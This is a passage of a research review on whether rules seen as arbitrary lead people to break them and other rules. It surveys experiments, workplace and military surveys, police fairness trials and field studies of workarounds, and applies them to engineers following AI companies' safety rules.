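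In one experiment, 8,340 Americans took part in several waves before and after the 2024 presidential election. Each participant saw 20 coins, worth 10 pence each, and lost one every second until they pressed the space bar. The rule was to press it only after a minus sign changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds. When the instructions named no author, 57.8 percent of people obeyed. That fell to 52.6 percent when the author supported the participant's own party and 52.3 percent when the author supported the opposing party. Compliance was thus about 5 percentage points lower when the rule came from a stranger with no special authority rather than an anonymous experimenter, and the stranger's party made almost no difference.

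In a pilot study, the researchers asked 291 people whether they would impose the rule, and only 25 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans said yes. Just over half of the participants in the main study therefore followed a rule that most people like them would not have made. People who wouldn't impose a rule don't necessarily think it foolish, but this is still evidence that people don't need to agree with a rule to follow it.

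Participants who felt close to the rule's author obeyed slightly more often (55.7 percent) than those who felt distant (50.3 percent). This fits Tyler's view that people's relationship with an authority affects their obedience. However, participants rated their closeness after doing the task, so some who had broken the rule may have distanced themselves from its author to justify doing so.

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports another experiment, with a machine in place of the political opponent. In it, 977 Americans did the coin task after reading that either ChatGPT or another online worker had chosen the rule. The rule-following rates were 64.3 percent for ChatGPT and 63.9 percent for the human. A sample of this size could have missed a real difference of 5 or 6 points, but not a general refusal to take orders from a machine. The result is somewhat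 reassuring for a company that uses an AI system to draft its internal rules, but participants had seen no evidence of how competent either rule-maker was. Engineers who have watched an AI system make mistakes in their own field might well judge its rules more harshly.

### Empty reasons and uneven enforcement

If people defer so readily to a rule without a reason, a bad reason might satisfy them as well as a good one. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested something similar in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). A researcher approached people who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 percent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 percent if she said only that she had to make copies, which didn't explain why she should go first.

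The empty reason worked no better than no reason when the researcher had 20 pages to copy. In both cases 24 percent of people agreed, compared with 42 percent when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. People often leave this out when they cite the experiment to show that any reason will do. The experiment was small, with 120 people divided among six versions. Valerie Folkes partly repeated it in 1985 and found that people were less willing to give way if the reason was something the person asking could control, such as not wanting to wait. That suggests they were listening to the reason, even for a small favour.

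People in the photocopier experiment were free to refuse the stranger's request, unlike engineers who are subject to a rule, but the same pattern is plausible for safety rules. An engineer may tick an extra box when the reason given is that it is "required for safety", which is hardly more informative than needing to make copies. She will probably want a better explanation for a review that takes a day.

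Borry et al. tested two of DeHart-Davis's five attributes of good rules, written form and consistent application. They asked participants to imagine being a supervisor whose organisation's rule required them to suspend an employee for missing work or arriving late too often without an excuse, and to say whether they would follow the rule or break it. Among 74 public administration students, 68 percent said they would follow the rule if it was written down, but only 36 percent if it was not.

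The second experiment used 150 public works managers in the south-eastern United States and varied both attributes. The percentages are the shares of managers who said they would suspend the employee.

| | Others apply the rule inconsistently | Others apply the rule consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten rule | 34% | 66% |
| Written rule | 81% | 97% |

These differences are much larger than any that a rule's purpose or author produced in the traffic-light and coin tasks. They support claim (a) for one kind of perceived arbitrariness, the belief that a rule applies only to some people. They also suggest that people will tolerate a rule that seems illogical. Borry et al. concede that the suspension rule may seem too rigid and illogical to some people, yet almost every manager would enforce it if it was written and everyone else enforced it too.

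These numbers may not apply directly to engineers, for two reasons. First, the managers were deciding whether to punish somebody else. If other supervisors had let their own staff off, a manager might break the rule out of fairness to the employee, a motive that an engineer skipping her own sign-off doesn't have. Second, the managers were predicting their behaviour in an imaginary case, and it is easier to say you would suspend someone than to do it. Still, the gap between written and unwritten rules should concern any AI company whose staff learn the exceptions to its safety rules by word of mouth.

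### From an unjust law to unrelated laws

The experiments described so far each involved only one rule, so they don't test claim (b), which is about other rules. Legal scholars had long asserted that an unjust law breeds contempt for the rest of the law. Nadler found no experiment testing this, so she ran three and published them in 2005 in *Flouting the Law*.

In the first experiment, 98 students read six newspaper stories, supposedly so that researchers could study their reactions to the journalism. Three stories had nothing to do with law. The others described laws or proposed laws on the seizure of property, income tax, and landlords' searches of tenants' homes. One group read versions that stressed the benefits of these laws, while the other read versions that stressed the harm, such as the threat to tenants' privacy. A different experimenter then introduced what appeared to be a separate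 study and asked the students how likely they were, from 0 to 100 percent, to commit each of eight offences, including parking illegally, copying software, drink-driving, and eating something in a grocery shop without paying.

Students who had read about unjust laws said they were more likely to break other laws, by 0.41 standard deviations on the combined scale. A randomly chosen student from the "unjust" group would score higher than one from the other group about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the stories had no effect. Of the eight offences, only copying software showed a statistically significant difference on its own. None of the students guessed that the two studies were connected, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought Nadler wanted.

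This is a modest effect from about half an hour of reading, and it is the most direct experimental support for claim (b). But the students reported only their intentions, and nobody observed whether they later stole food or parked illegally. Reading about a bad law may make people more willing to *admit* to copying software without making them copy more of it.

In her other two experiments, Nadler measured something closer to conduct by having participants decide a case as jurors. They first read about a real young man who had walked away while his friend was attacking a seven-year-old girl, whom the friend then murdered. Some read that the young man received a year in prison, and others that he went unpunished. They then judged a homeless man who had clearly stolen a shopping trolley. It would be his third serious conviction, so a guilty verdict meant life in prison without parole. The judge's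 instructions required jurors to convict him regardless of sympathy, and Nadler counted a not guilty verdict as defiance of the law.

Among 228 students, the first case made no overall difference. Forty-three percent of those who had read about the unjust outcome acquitted the homeless man, compared with 41 percent who had read about the just one. Women acquitted more often after the unjust outcome and men after the just one, which Nadler had not expected and could explain only tentatively. She then repeated the experiment online with 149 adults, and the predicted effect appeared in both sexes. Thirty-nine percent acquitted after the unjust outcome, compared with 16 percent after the just outcome and 24 percent of those who had read about neither. The differences from the 24 percent group were not significant, so the experiment can't establish whether the unjust outcome weakened obedience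 or the just outcome strengthened it.

Acquitting this defendant is also doubtful evidence of contempt for the law in general. Life in prison for taking a trolley looks even more disproportionate to someone who has just seen a man go free after abandoning a child. She might acquit from a sense of proportion and still obey every rule she considers reasonable.

Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, measured actual behaviour. They first asked students about their views on abortion. A week later, the students read about the trial of a doctor accused of carrying out an illegal late abortion. Some read that the jury convicted him and others that it acquitted him. At the end of the session, the experimenter asked them to put their pens in a box. The researchers had numbered the pens in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so they could tell who had kept one.

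After a conviction, 25 percent of the students with a strong moral commitment to legal abortion took their pens, compared with 4 percent of the others. After an acquittal, none of the committed students did, compared with 15 percent of the others. The effect is in the predicted direction and involves a rule unrelated to abortion or courts. But the published percentages and test result imply that the 25 percent was three students out of 12 and the 4 percent was one out of 28, so two students taking their pens out of forgetfulness could have produced most of the effect.

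The experiment also varied the fairness of the trial. In the unfair version, the jury was packed with opponents of abortion and the judge stopped the defendant from making a closing statement. Fairness made no significant difference to how many people took pens. Tyler's theory predicts that a fair procedure protects an authority even when people dislike the outcome. Mullen and Nadler suggest that this protection weakens when the outcome offends a moral conviction, because people then judge the procedure by whether it gave the right answer.

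In a second study, 106 people wrote about an immoral act they had witnessed or heard about, a time when they were angry, or an ordinary Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails would let them earn extra money. Seventy-six percent of those who had written about an immoral act reported tails, compared with 63 percent of those who had written about anger and 60 percent of those who had written about Tuesday. Only the 76 percent was significantly higher than the 50 percent that honest reporting would produce on average. However, the immoral-act group had just 25 people, and the gap between it and the others could easily be due to chance.

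Together, these studies make it somewhat more likely that injustice in one place encourages misconduct in another. Applying this to safety rules raises a further problem, because a rule can be illogical without being unjust. Nadler extends her conclusion to laws that seem "downright foolish", but she tested laws that threatened people's liberty and a case in which a guilty man escaped punishment. Engineers might react similarly if managers waived a safety review for a profitable product and then disciplined a junior colleague for missing one. But entering the same information twice on a form doesn't involve anyone's moral convictions, so it may only annoy engineers.

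### Seeing one rule broken and breaking another

People might also neglect other rules because they see a colleague break one, whatever they think of the rule itself. Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, studied this in a Berlin laboratory. Each participant first saw how one earlier participant had behaved in a simple test of honesty. The earlier participant had to report truthfully the number on a marked die on a screen, but earned the reported number in euros. Some participants saw an honest report and others saw a lie.

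The observers then did one of three tasks. Some did the same die task. Others had to say which half of a screen contained more dots, although the wrong answer often paid more. The rest had to walk a figure past five red traffic lights, waiting at each until it turned green, while their money ran down. A separate group of students judged the dot rule to be more similar to the die rule than the traffic light rule was.

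In a follow-up experiment, everyone did the die task first and the traffic light task last. In the die task, some could report any number, while for others the computer accepted only the true number. The percentages below show how often observers broke the rule of the task listed in the first column.

| Observer's task | After seeing honesty | After seeing a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 64% | 84% |
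| Dots | 52% | 72% |
| Traffic lights | 55% | 61% |
| Traffic lights, after a chance to lie about the die | 61% | 79% |
| Traffic lights, after a forced honest report | 71% | 71% |

Seeing a lie affected the similar dots task about as much as the die task. The effect on the traffic lights was much smaller and could have been chance, though with only 46 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. If similarity also matters at work, spillover should be greater between similar rules. An engineer who sees a colleague record a review that never happened might become more willing to tidy up her own test results, since both involve honest reporting, but remain as careful about where she stores model weights.

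The follow-up suggests how the damage could spread to other rules. Observers who saw a lie were more likely to lie about the die themselves (67 percent, versus 40 percent of those who did not), and they then jumped more traffic lights. Goerg and colleagues describe this as a slippery slope, in which breaking one rule makes it easier to break another. When the computer prevented observers from lying about the die, seeing someone else lie no longer affected how often they jumped the lights.

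Forcing people to tell the truth stopped the bad example from spreading but didn't make people more obedient overall. On average, people who had been free to lie jumped 69 percent of the lights, and people who had been forced to tell the truth jumped 71 percent. These totals weaken the case for software that makes a rule impossible to break. The experiment is also a poor test of whether enforcing a useless rule uses up people's patience for useful ones, since reporting the number on a die takes a few seconds.

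Goerg and colleagues also tested the idea in a workplace. They hired 99 people for €30 each to enter details of library books into a database, without telling them they were in an experiment. For the first 25 minutes, some of the workers collected information about celebrities who had evaded taxes or been accused of it. The others spent that time on books or on biographies that left out the tax affairs. Everyone then catalogued books alone for two and a half hours, beside a container of 20 pens they didn't need.

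Of the workers who had read newspaper articles about tax evasion, 32 percent stole at least one pen, compared with 4 percent of those who had worked only on books. Among workers who had read biographies, 25 percent stole a pen if the biographies included tax evasion, and none did if they didn't. Reading about tax evasion hardly changed the number of books workers catalogued. These results fit the laboratory finding about similarity, because another group of people had judged tax evasion to be more like stealing from an employer than like working too little. The numbers are small, but the effect appeared twice, and this is a rare case in which researchers secretly observed people breaking a workplace rule.

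The best-known experiments of this kind are the six in *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), which Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg ran on the streets of Groningen in the Netherlands. In one, they attached flyers to bicycles parked beside a wall with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the wall was clean, 33 percent of the cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground or hung it on another bicycle, compared with 69 percent after the researchers covered the wall in graffiti. In another, an envelope that visibly contained a €5 note stuck out of a letterbox. Thirteen percent of passers-by stole it when the letterbox was clean, and 27 percent did when it had graffiti on it.

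Later work supports a narrower version of this. *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation* (Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring, 2015) reports three field experiments in which signs of one violation led people to commit others, but only when little was at stake. *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker, 2014), however, disputed how the Groningen team had run and analysed its experiments. In any experiment in a public place, people may copy each other, so a few early litterers can make an effect look larger and more certain than it is.

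If the effect occurs only when the stakes are low, an AI company should worry more about unread logs and carelessly completed forms than about the theft of model weights. Some accidents begin with an unread log, so how reassuring this is depends on claim (c).

These studies all began with rules that most people think are sensible, such as those against tax evasion and graffiti. They therefore support the part of claim (b) about seeing others break rules, but not the part about people's opinion of a rule. The two could still work in sequence if some engineers ignore a rule they think is pointless, and colleagues who see this become more careless about similar rules, including ones they believe in. In that case, a company could interrupt the process by openly abolishing the pointless rule, because engineers could no longer set a bad example by breaking it.

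### Software developers

Very few people in these experiments had a professional stake in the rules they faced. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested people closer to AI engineers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios and asked what they would do. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The code tells members to avoid harm and respect privacy, among other things.

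The code made no detectable difference to the developers' answers. Its principles were probably too general to change anyone's mind about a particular case, or the developers already agreed with them. Both explanations are more likely than perceived arbitrariness, since few developers would object to avoiding harm. Either way, making a rule sound reasonable doesn't guarantee that it will affect what experts do. The developers again reported only what they intended to do, and the code was advice from a professional body, whereas an engineer who ignores her company's safety framework can lose her job.

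None of these experiments measured how experts who thought one safety rule was illogical behaved under other rules. The traffic-light and coin tasks each had only one rule, which was pointless. Nadler's experiments included other rules, but the participants were not experts and the experiments tested injustice rather than illogicality. Goerg and colleagues observed real conduct, but they showed people a violation rather than a bad rule.

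None of the existing experiments separates the effect of a rule's arbitrariness from the effect of its burden. To do this, researchers could hire engineers for a week to maintain a computer system under ten safety rules. In one group, the first rule would be a pointless sign-off that takes half an hour. A second group would have an equally slow sign-off with a good reason that the researchers explain. A third would have no sign-off. The researchers would secretly record how often each group skipped the other nine rules, and how many engineers reported a suspicious result planted in the logs. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of arbitrariness, because their sign-offs would take equally long. Comparing each with the third would show whether the pointless rule made engineers' behavior worse or the explained one improved it.

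Recruiting enough engineers would be difficult. Suppose that 20 percent of engineers given the sensible sign-off failed to report the suspicious result, compared with 30 percent of those given the pointless one. The researchers would need about 290 engineers in each group, or nearly 900 in total, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, whereas Nadler's first experiment had 98 students.

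## Surveys of employees and soldiers

Nobody has run that experiment, but researchers have surveyed thousands of bank staff, soldiers, council employees and builders about the rules they work under. Unlike most laboratory participants, these people have jobs to lose and deadlines that tempt them to cut corners. But surveys mostly record what people believe and what they say they do, and researchers have to infer whether the belief caused the behaviour.

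### Values and punishment in companies

Tyler and Steven Blader tested the legitimacy theory on employees in two surveys published in 2005. They asked how often people followed policies (compliance), followed them when nobody would know (deference), and neglected them (rule-breaking). In an article for NYU Stern, the business school where Blader taught, they compared two explanations. One was that people follow rules because of their values: they think the organisation's authority is legitimate and its moral values are close to their own. The other was that they expect managers to notice what they do and reward or punish them for it.

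The first survey covered 540 employees of a multinational bank, who had worked there for 13 years on average. Their values predicted how well they said they followed rules better than their expectations of detection and punishment did. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence* reports that the second survey covered 4,430 employees across the United States and 831 supervisors. Values again mattered more than detection and punishment for deference and rule-breaking, but they mattered less for ordinary compliance. Tyler and Blader had not predicted this exception, but it is plausible, because monitoring works on conduct that managers can see.

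The second survey also asked supervisors to rate their employees, because people may exaggerate their own obedience. Tyler and Blader concluded from all the evidence that values generally matter more. But supervisors can't see what employees do when no one is watching, so their ratings are weak evidence of deference. Supervisors may also mistake politeness for obedience.

The two surveys are far from enough to support the Institute for Public Relations' advice that managers reduce or eliminate monitoring. In the second survey, employees who expected to be caught reported breaking fewer rules, and neither survey measured what happened when a company stopped monitoring. In other research, punishment appears to matter more. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* asked two groups of business managers to read about imaginary environmental offences and say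 how likely they would be to commit them. Credible legal sanctions were among the strongest deterrents, as was the prospect that people in the firm who mattered to the managers would find out.

Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, reports that employees thought their supervisors used fair procedures even when implementing policies that the employees generally considered unfair. People can evidently think well of someone who applies a policy they object to. An engineer who despises a threshold may still tell her own manager about a worrying test result, even if she wouldn't tell the committee that set the threshold.

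### Police officers and soldiers in Iraq

Tyler, Callahan and Frost (2007), in *Armed, and Dangerous (?)*, asked similar questions of 209 American law enforcement officers and 210 soldiers on active duty in Iraq. The law enforcement officers came from a federal agency and a large city police force, and nearly all the soldiers were enlisted. Both groups work in strict hierarchies but often make decisions with no superior present, much like an engineer running a job at night.

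The table shows how strongly each belief predicted each kind of behaviour after the researchers controlled for the other beliefs and for characteristics such as age and education. Zero means no relationship, and an asterisk marks a figure that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Group and behaviour | Legitimacy | Moral congruence | Rewards and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement: meeting job requirements | 0.11 | 0.48* | −0.09 |
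| Law enforcement: complying with rules | 0.28* | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Law enforcement: deferring to policies | 0.34* | 0.24* | −0.02 |
| Soldiers: meeting job requirements | 0.40* | 0.18* | −0.03 |
| Soldiers: complying with rules | 0.55* | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Soldiers: deferring to policies | 0.56* | 0.15* | 0.18* |

Legitimacy predicted rule-following much better than rewards and sanctions did, especially among soldiers. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to sanctions. Two of the four questions about them concerned the effect of good or bad work on pay, which may have little to do with obeying rules. None asked how likely the person was to be caught, the factor that had mattered in the larger survey of employees.

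The figures for legitimacy may also be too high, because the questions overlap. The legitimacy scale included the statement that people should follow organisational rules even if they think the rules are wrong, and the deference scale included a question about how often the person follows rules "without questioning them". Anyone who agrees with the statement is likely to report following rules this way, so part of the 0.56 may come from measuring the same attitude twice.

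Tyler and colleagues did not ask respondents whether the rules made sense. Their legitimacy scale measured willingness to obey a rule despite thinking it wrong, and their moral congruence scale covered the values and goals of the organisation and work group. The closest items were in the scales for fair procedure, which covered whether the organisation applied its rules consistently and whether people got an honest explanation for decisions. These items correspond to two kinds of perceived arbitrariness, but the researchers combined them with others and did not report their separate effects.

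Law enforcement officers' views of whether their organisation was fair depended more on respectful treatment by a supervisor (0.36) than on the quality of the organisation's decision-making, which included consistency (0.13). Among soldiers the two were closer, at 0.24 and 0.19. Fair procedure predicted legitimacy, while pay and the fairness of outcomes did not. But everything the researchers measured accounted for only 11 percent of the differences in legitimacy among officers and 19 percent among soldiers. Other factors must explain most of the differences in deference among soldiers, perhaps temperament or upbringing, which a commander can't change by explaining orders better.

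The way Tyler and colleagues recruited participants may have made the results look better than they should. Commanders who agreed to take part invited their own soldiers, and commanders of units with serious disciplinary problems were probably less willing to agree. The survey also did not separate trivial rules from serious ones. One of its five questions on compliance was about following regulations on working hours, so a soldier could score well by being punctual while treating civilians badly. Because the survey combined obedience to all rules into one score, it cannot show whether contempt for one rule had spread to another, as claim (b) requires.

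### Asking directly about pointless rules

Besides the two vignette experiments, Borry et al. surveyed employees of a college town and a mental health department in the south-eastern United States, with 713 usable responses. One question, very close to claim (a), asked whether they would find a way around a rule they thought was pointless. The average answer was 3.0 on a scale from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), so the typical employee disagreed.

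Few people will admit in a survey backed by the head of their organisation that they evade its rules, even when the researchers promise confidentiality. Differences between employees are therefore more informative than the average. Employees who assumed that rules exist for a purpose were less likely to say they would evade a pointless one, with a correlation of 0.34. This gives some support to claim (a), but the relationship is modest and concerns faith in rules generally, not opinions of a particular rule. Borry et al. used both answers in a single measure of attitudes to rule-following, so they did not test whether the first explained the second.

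Employees who said that many or all of their workplace's rules were consistently applied scored about 0.7 points higher on the 12-point measure than those who said that few or none were. This difference is small compared with those in the vignettes. Consistency was associated with better attitudes only where many or all of the rules were in writing. People may struggle to tell whether managers are applying a rule evenly if nobody has written it down.

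Surveys about computer security are closer to the daily work of AI engineers. In *Out of Fear or Desire?* (2011), Jai-Yeol Son surveyed 602 American employees and found that legitimacy and shared values explained more of the differences in compliance with security policies than the certainty and severity of punishment did, as Tyler and Blader would expect. Burcu Bulgurcu, Hasan Cavusoglu and Izak Benbasat (2010) surveyed 464 employees and emphasised the benefits and burdens of complying. Employees who thought that complying with security policy would get in the way of their work viewed compliance less favourably, and so had less intention to comply. That fits the compliance budget, in which burden matters more than arbitrariness.

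The two results are compatible, because an employee may accept that the security team has the right to set a password policy and still resent the time it takes her to follow it. But neither survey shows how much of her resentment would remain if the policy took just as long to follow and she understood the reason for it.

### Builders who call their rules impractical

*A mixed-methods strategy to analyse the dynamics of safety violations* (Tsang, Memon and Rowlinson, 2025) analysed 365 questionnaires from the Hong Kong building industry. Twelve items described possible faults in safety rules. Some concerned burden, such as making a job less efficient. Others described perceived arbitrariness almost exactly: rules that were factually incorrect, irrelevant to the task, unnecessary for doing the job safely, or there only to protect management.

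This survey could have been the best available test of claim (a) among people doing dangerous work, but its measure was flawed. The items fell into three groups, which the researchers called efficiency, effectiveness and relevance. They had to drop relevance, the group closest to arbitrariness, because its items did not form a single consistent measure. The other two had large effects in opposite directions (+4.4 and −5.5) on how far workers felt able or pushed to break rules. Apart from the figures for rule quality, no other figure in the model was much above 1. Results like these often mean that two measures overlap too much for the model to separate their effects, so they don't show whether good or bad rules make people safer.

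Workers' intention to commit violations predicted whether they did so, and their sense of control best predicted that intention. The questions on control included whether a lack of resources led to violations and whether people could finish faster by another method. Attitudes to following rules were a much weaker predictor. The norms of co-workers and supervisors had no clear effect, although the example of other players did in the traffic-light experiments.

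Tsang and colleagues then interviewed 37 managers, supervisors and workers. In answers about what affects compliance, matters of control came up in 21 interviews and the safety rules themselves in only six. Interviewees described teams of skilled workers who took on urgent jobs for extra pay and concentrated on getting them done. A clearer explanation of the harness rule would do little to improve compliance by a scaffolder whose bonus depends on finishing that day. The same may be true of an engineer in the week before a launch.

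People's answers about whether they follow bad rules can be hard to interpret. For *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, Lestari, Sunindijo and colleagues (2020) surveyed 311 workers, supervisors and managers on three large building sites in Indonesia. On average, respondents found the safety procedures impractical and hard to understand, but agreed that everyone followed them.

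Taken literally, these answers are strong evidence against claim (a). Indonesian workers may obey rules they think are bad, and Lestari and colleagues note that the country's culture discourages questioning authority. But the same respondents also indicated that people ignored safety rules to meet project goals, so their answers can't all be entirely true. The researchers asked their questions face to face, though anonymously, and "everyone follows procedures" is the safe thing to tell a stranger on a building site. US Army officers have likewise certified training that never took place.

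Respondents were also unwilling to report colleagues who worked unsafely. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, people keep quiet because they have broken rules themselves. Lestari and colleagues suggest that the workers kept quiet out of loyalty to their work group instead. If so, promising not to punish minor breaches wouldn't make them speak up.

### Fair enforcement of a doubtful law

In *Nurturing regulatory compliance* (2009), Kristina Murphy, Tyler and Amy Curtis examined whether fair procedure still works when people doubt the rule itself. They observed that earlier research had asked whether people saw the authorities as legitimate but had neglected whether they saw the laws that way. An engineer can likewise judge the legitimacy of the safety committee separately from that of its threshold.

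Surveys on taxation, social security and law enforcement all found that the link between fair treatment and compliance was stronger among people who questioned the legitimacy of the law than among those who accepted it. If engineers are similar, a company has most to gain from listening to them and applying its rules evenly when a rule looks illogical. That would help managers, who can usually change how they enforce a rule sooner than they can redesign it.

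People who accept a law mostly obey it already, so fair treatment has less room to improve their behaviour than that of people who doubt the law. This may explain part of the result. The practical advice would still be the same, provided that fair treatment really causes the compliance.

The finding is somewhat at odds with Mullen and Nadler's small experiment, in which the fairness of the trial made no clear difference to how many students took pens. Perhaps fairness reassures people who doubt a rule but not people who are outraged by it. Most disputes about safety thresholds probably involve doubt, but a rule that an engineer believes will get people killed could cause outrage.

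### Whether the belief comes first

People who break a rule have a motive to call it senseless afterwards, because "the rule was stupid" sounds better than "I was in a hurry", and this weakens all of these surveys. Most of them also asked about beliefs and behaviour at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

A third factor, such as workload, could also lead engineers both to see a rule as arbitrary and to break it. Suppose that 50 of a company's 100 engineers are overworked. Of these, 60 percent skip a review and 60 percent call it pointless. Among the other 50, both figures are 20 percent. Suppose also that within each group, an engineer's opinion of the review has no effect on whether she skips it. A survey of the whole company would still show that half of those who call the review pointless skip it, compared with a third of the rest. A researcher who didn't ask about workload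 would conclude that perceived arbitrariness encourages violations.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about workload, as the better surveys of this kind do, but they can't measure everything. A more convincing method would be to ask engineers what they think of a rule before it takes effect and then check the company's logs to see who follows it. Engineers wouldn't have to report their own violations, and they couldn't be criticizing the rule to excuse having broken it. Overwork could still cause both a low opinion of the rule and a failure to follow it.

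Criminologists have debated whether fairer treatment by the police makes people more likely to obey the law. Tyler et al. (2015) described policymakers' growing interest in legitimacy as an example of psychology contributing to evidence-based policy. Two years later, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*. They accepted that people who think the police treat them fairly also tend to see the police as legitimate and to report obeying the law, but argued that nobody had shown that changing officers' behavior would change public compliance. People who already dislike authority may both remember encounters with the police as unfair and break more laws.

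Tyler replied to Nagin and Telep in *Procedural Justice and Policing: A Rush to Judgment?* (2017), citing the wider research on fairness, including workplace studies. Some of that research is experimental, so their objection does not refute the whole theory. But it can still be raised against Tyler's own surveys of employees and soldiers. He and his colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that their data came from a single point in time and that they could draw only tentative conclusions about causes.

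A meta-analysis by Glenn Walters and Colin Bolger (2019) supported the idea that fair treatment promotes belief in legitimacy, which in turn promotes compliance. Pooling studies makes an estimate more precise, but it can't remove a bias that most of the studies share, such as a tendency for overworked people to answer surveys in the same misleading way.

### Trials of fairer treatment

Trials avoid this problem by changing how people are treated and measuring the effects. Most have involved training police officers to treat the public more fairly. David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) ran one at 120 high-crime locations in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, comparing officers who received 40 hours of training in procedural justice with officers who did not. The trained officers behaved more respectfully and made far fewer arrests, and recorded crime fell by 14 percent relative to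 the comparison locations. Residents' ratings of police legitimacy did not clearly improve, however, so if the training reduced crime, it may not have done so in the way Tyler's theory describes.

For engineers, it matters more whether such training changes how well officers follow their own organisation's rules. In 2020, George Wood, Tyler and Andrew Papachristos reported that a training programme for more than 8,000 Chicago officers cut complaints against them by 10 percent and their use of force by 6 percent. The department trained officers in stages, so the researchers could compare those already trained with those still waiting. A later reanalysis with better statistical methods found no clear effect on complaints and only borderline evidence of less force, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit.

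A trial with police in Seattle is a closer parallel to the relationship between an engineer and her manager. Emily Owens and colleagues (2018) studied a programme in which supervisors held non-disciplinary meetings with randomly chosen officers to discuss a recent incident. Supervisors listened to the officers and treated them as the department hoped officers would treat the public. In the following weeks, those officers were less likely to resolve incidents by making an arrest, and there were signs that they used force less often. This is evidence that being heard by a superior can change how people use their discretion when the superior isn't there. It doesn't show that the officers followed more rules, since arrests are often lawful.

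Attempts to treat people more fairly can also fail when managers impose them as one more rule. In Queensland, Australia, police officers who followed a respectful script at roadside breath tests improved drivers' opinions of the police. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland and found that it left drivers, if anything, less satisfied. In later interviews, the officers described poor communication and resentment of how the newly reorganised police force was treating its staff.

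## Workarounds observed in hospitals, aviation, industry and research laboratories

Surveys and trials seldom capture the moment when someone skips a required step. Field researchers try to capture it by following people through a shift, reading machine logs, or asking someone to describe one time they broke a rule. This reveals causes that a questionnaire can miss, such as a scanner with a flat battery. But field studies are usually small and rarely have a comparison group, and people may behave better when they are being watched. These studies are therefore better evidence of why people break rules than of how much each reason matters.

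### Kinds of violation

In the book chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the psychologist James Reason describes most violations of safety rules as deliberate but not malicious. Researchers commonly sort violations into four kinds. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* (Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2018) applies these categories to 31 violations that 24 pharmacy staff in England and Wales described in interviews.

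| Kind | What happens | Example from a pharmacy | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | People take a shortcut so regularly that it becomes the normal way of working | Dispensing from prescriptions that the doctor has not signed | 14 |
| Situational | Conditions such as a shortage of staff make the rule hard or impossible to follow | Skipping steps in the accuracy check when the pharmacy is short-staffed | 8 |
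| Exceptional | Someone responds to an emergency or another rare event | Giving an out-of-date controlled drug to a dying patient who needs it urgently | 5 |
| Optimising | Someone pursues another goal, such as relieving boredom, or tests a limit that seems too strict | Repeatedly selling one customer a medicine meant for short-term use | 4 |

The interviewees chose which violations to mention, so the counts don't show how common each kind is. But the categories help to test claim (a). An engineer who thinks a rule is pointless may commit a routine or optimising violation, but she can commit a situational one even if she thinks the rule is excellent.

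Safety researchers distinguish "work as imagined", the job rule-writers have in mind, from "work as done", the job people actually do. Reason explains how the two can diverge. After an accident, managers often ban the action that contributed to it. Each ban shrinks the range of permitted actions, but the actions needed to finish the work may stay the same. Eventually, some jobs become impossible to do without breaking a rule. An AI company that adds a rule after every incident and never removes one could end up in the same position.

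Researchers disagree about how to regard the gap between safety rules and practice. In *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), Andrew Hale and David Borys contrast two views of the rules. In one, experts work out the safe way to do a job, and rules limit the choices of fallible workers, so managers should suppress violations. In the other, rules are local and changeable, and skilled workers help develop them from experience, so competence includes knowing how to adapt a rule to the case at hand.

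Each view suits some AI safety rules. An engineer can't learn from experience how to handle a catastrophe that has never happened, so she has good reason to accept an outside limit on access to model weights. But she may be much better than a committee at knowing which checks would catch a faulty training configuration.

Samuel Alper and Ben-Tzion Karsh reviewed research from several industries in *A systematic review of safety violations in industry* (2009). The causes they identified included problems with the rules themselves, competing goals, poor training and equipment that didn't meet workers' needs. Perceived arbitrariness is therefore only one of several possible explanations for violations. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting*, which drew on observations and interviews with 23 senior anaesthetists, also found that violations depended on the anaesthetist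 and the situation as well as the rule.

### Railway shunters and oil workers

Rebecca Lawton's *Not working to rule* (1998) examined violations by British railway shunters, the workers who join and separate wagons. Reason describes a rule that barred shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together, so they had to wait until the wagons stopped before climbing down to couple them. But the shackle was sometimes too short to reach between the stopped wagons. A shunter could then fasten it only at the moment of contact, when the impact briefly compressed the buffers, so he had to be standing between the wagons already.

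Shunters knew why the rule existed, because buffers crushed some of them to death every year. They broke it to get the job done. Lawton found that they generally saw violations as well-intentioned, and that time pressure and heavy workloads were prominent among their reasons. A manager who responds by explaining the danger again has misdiagnosed the problem, and longer shackles would do more good.

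Reason notes that people who first break a rule because they have to often discover that the forbidden method is easier, and keep using it when they could comply. Researchers who arrive a year later will find a routine violation and may be told that the rule was never practical.

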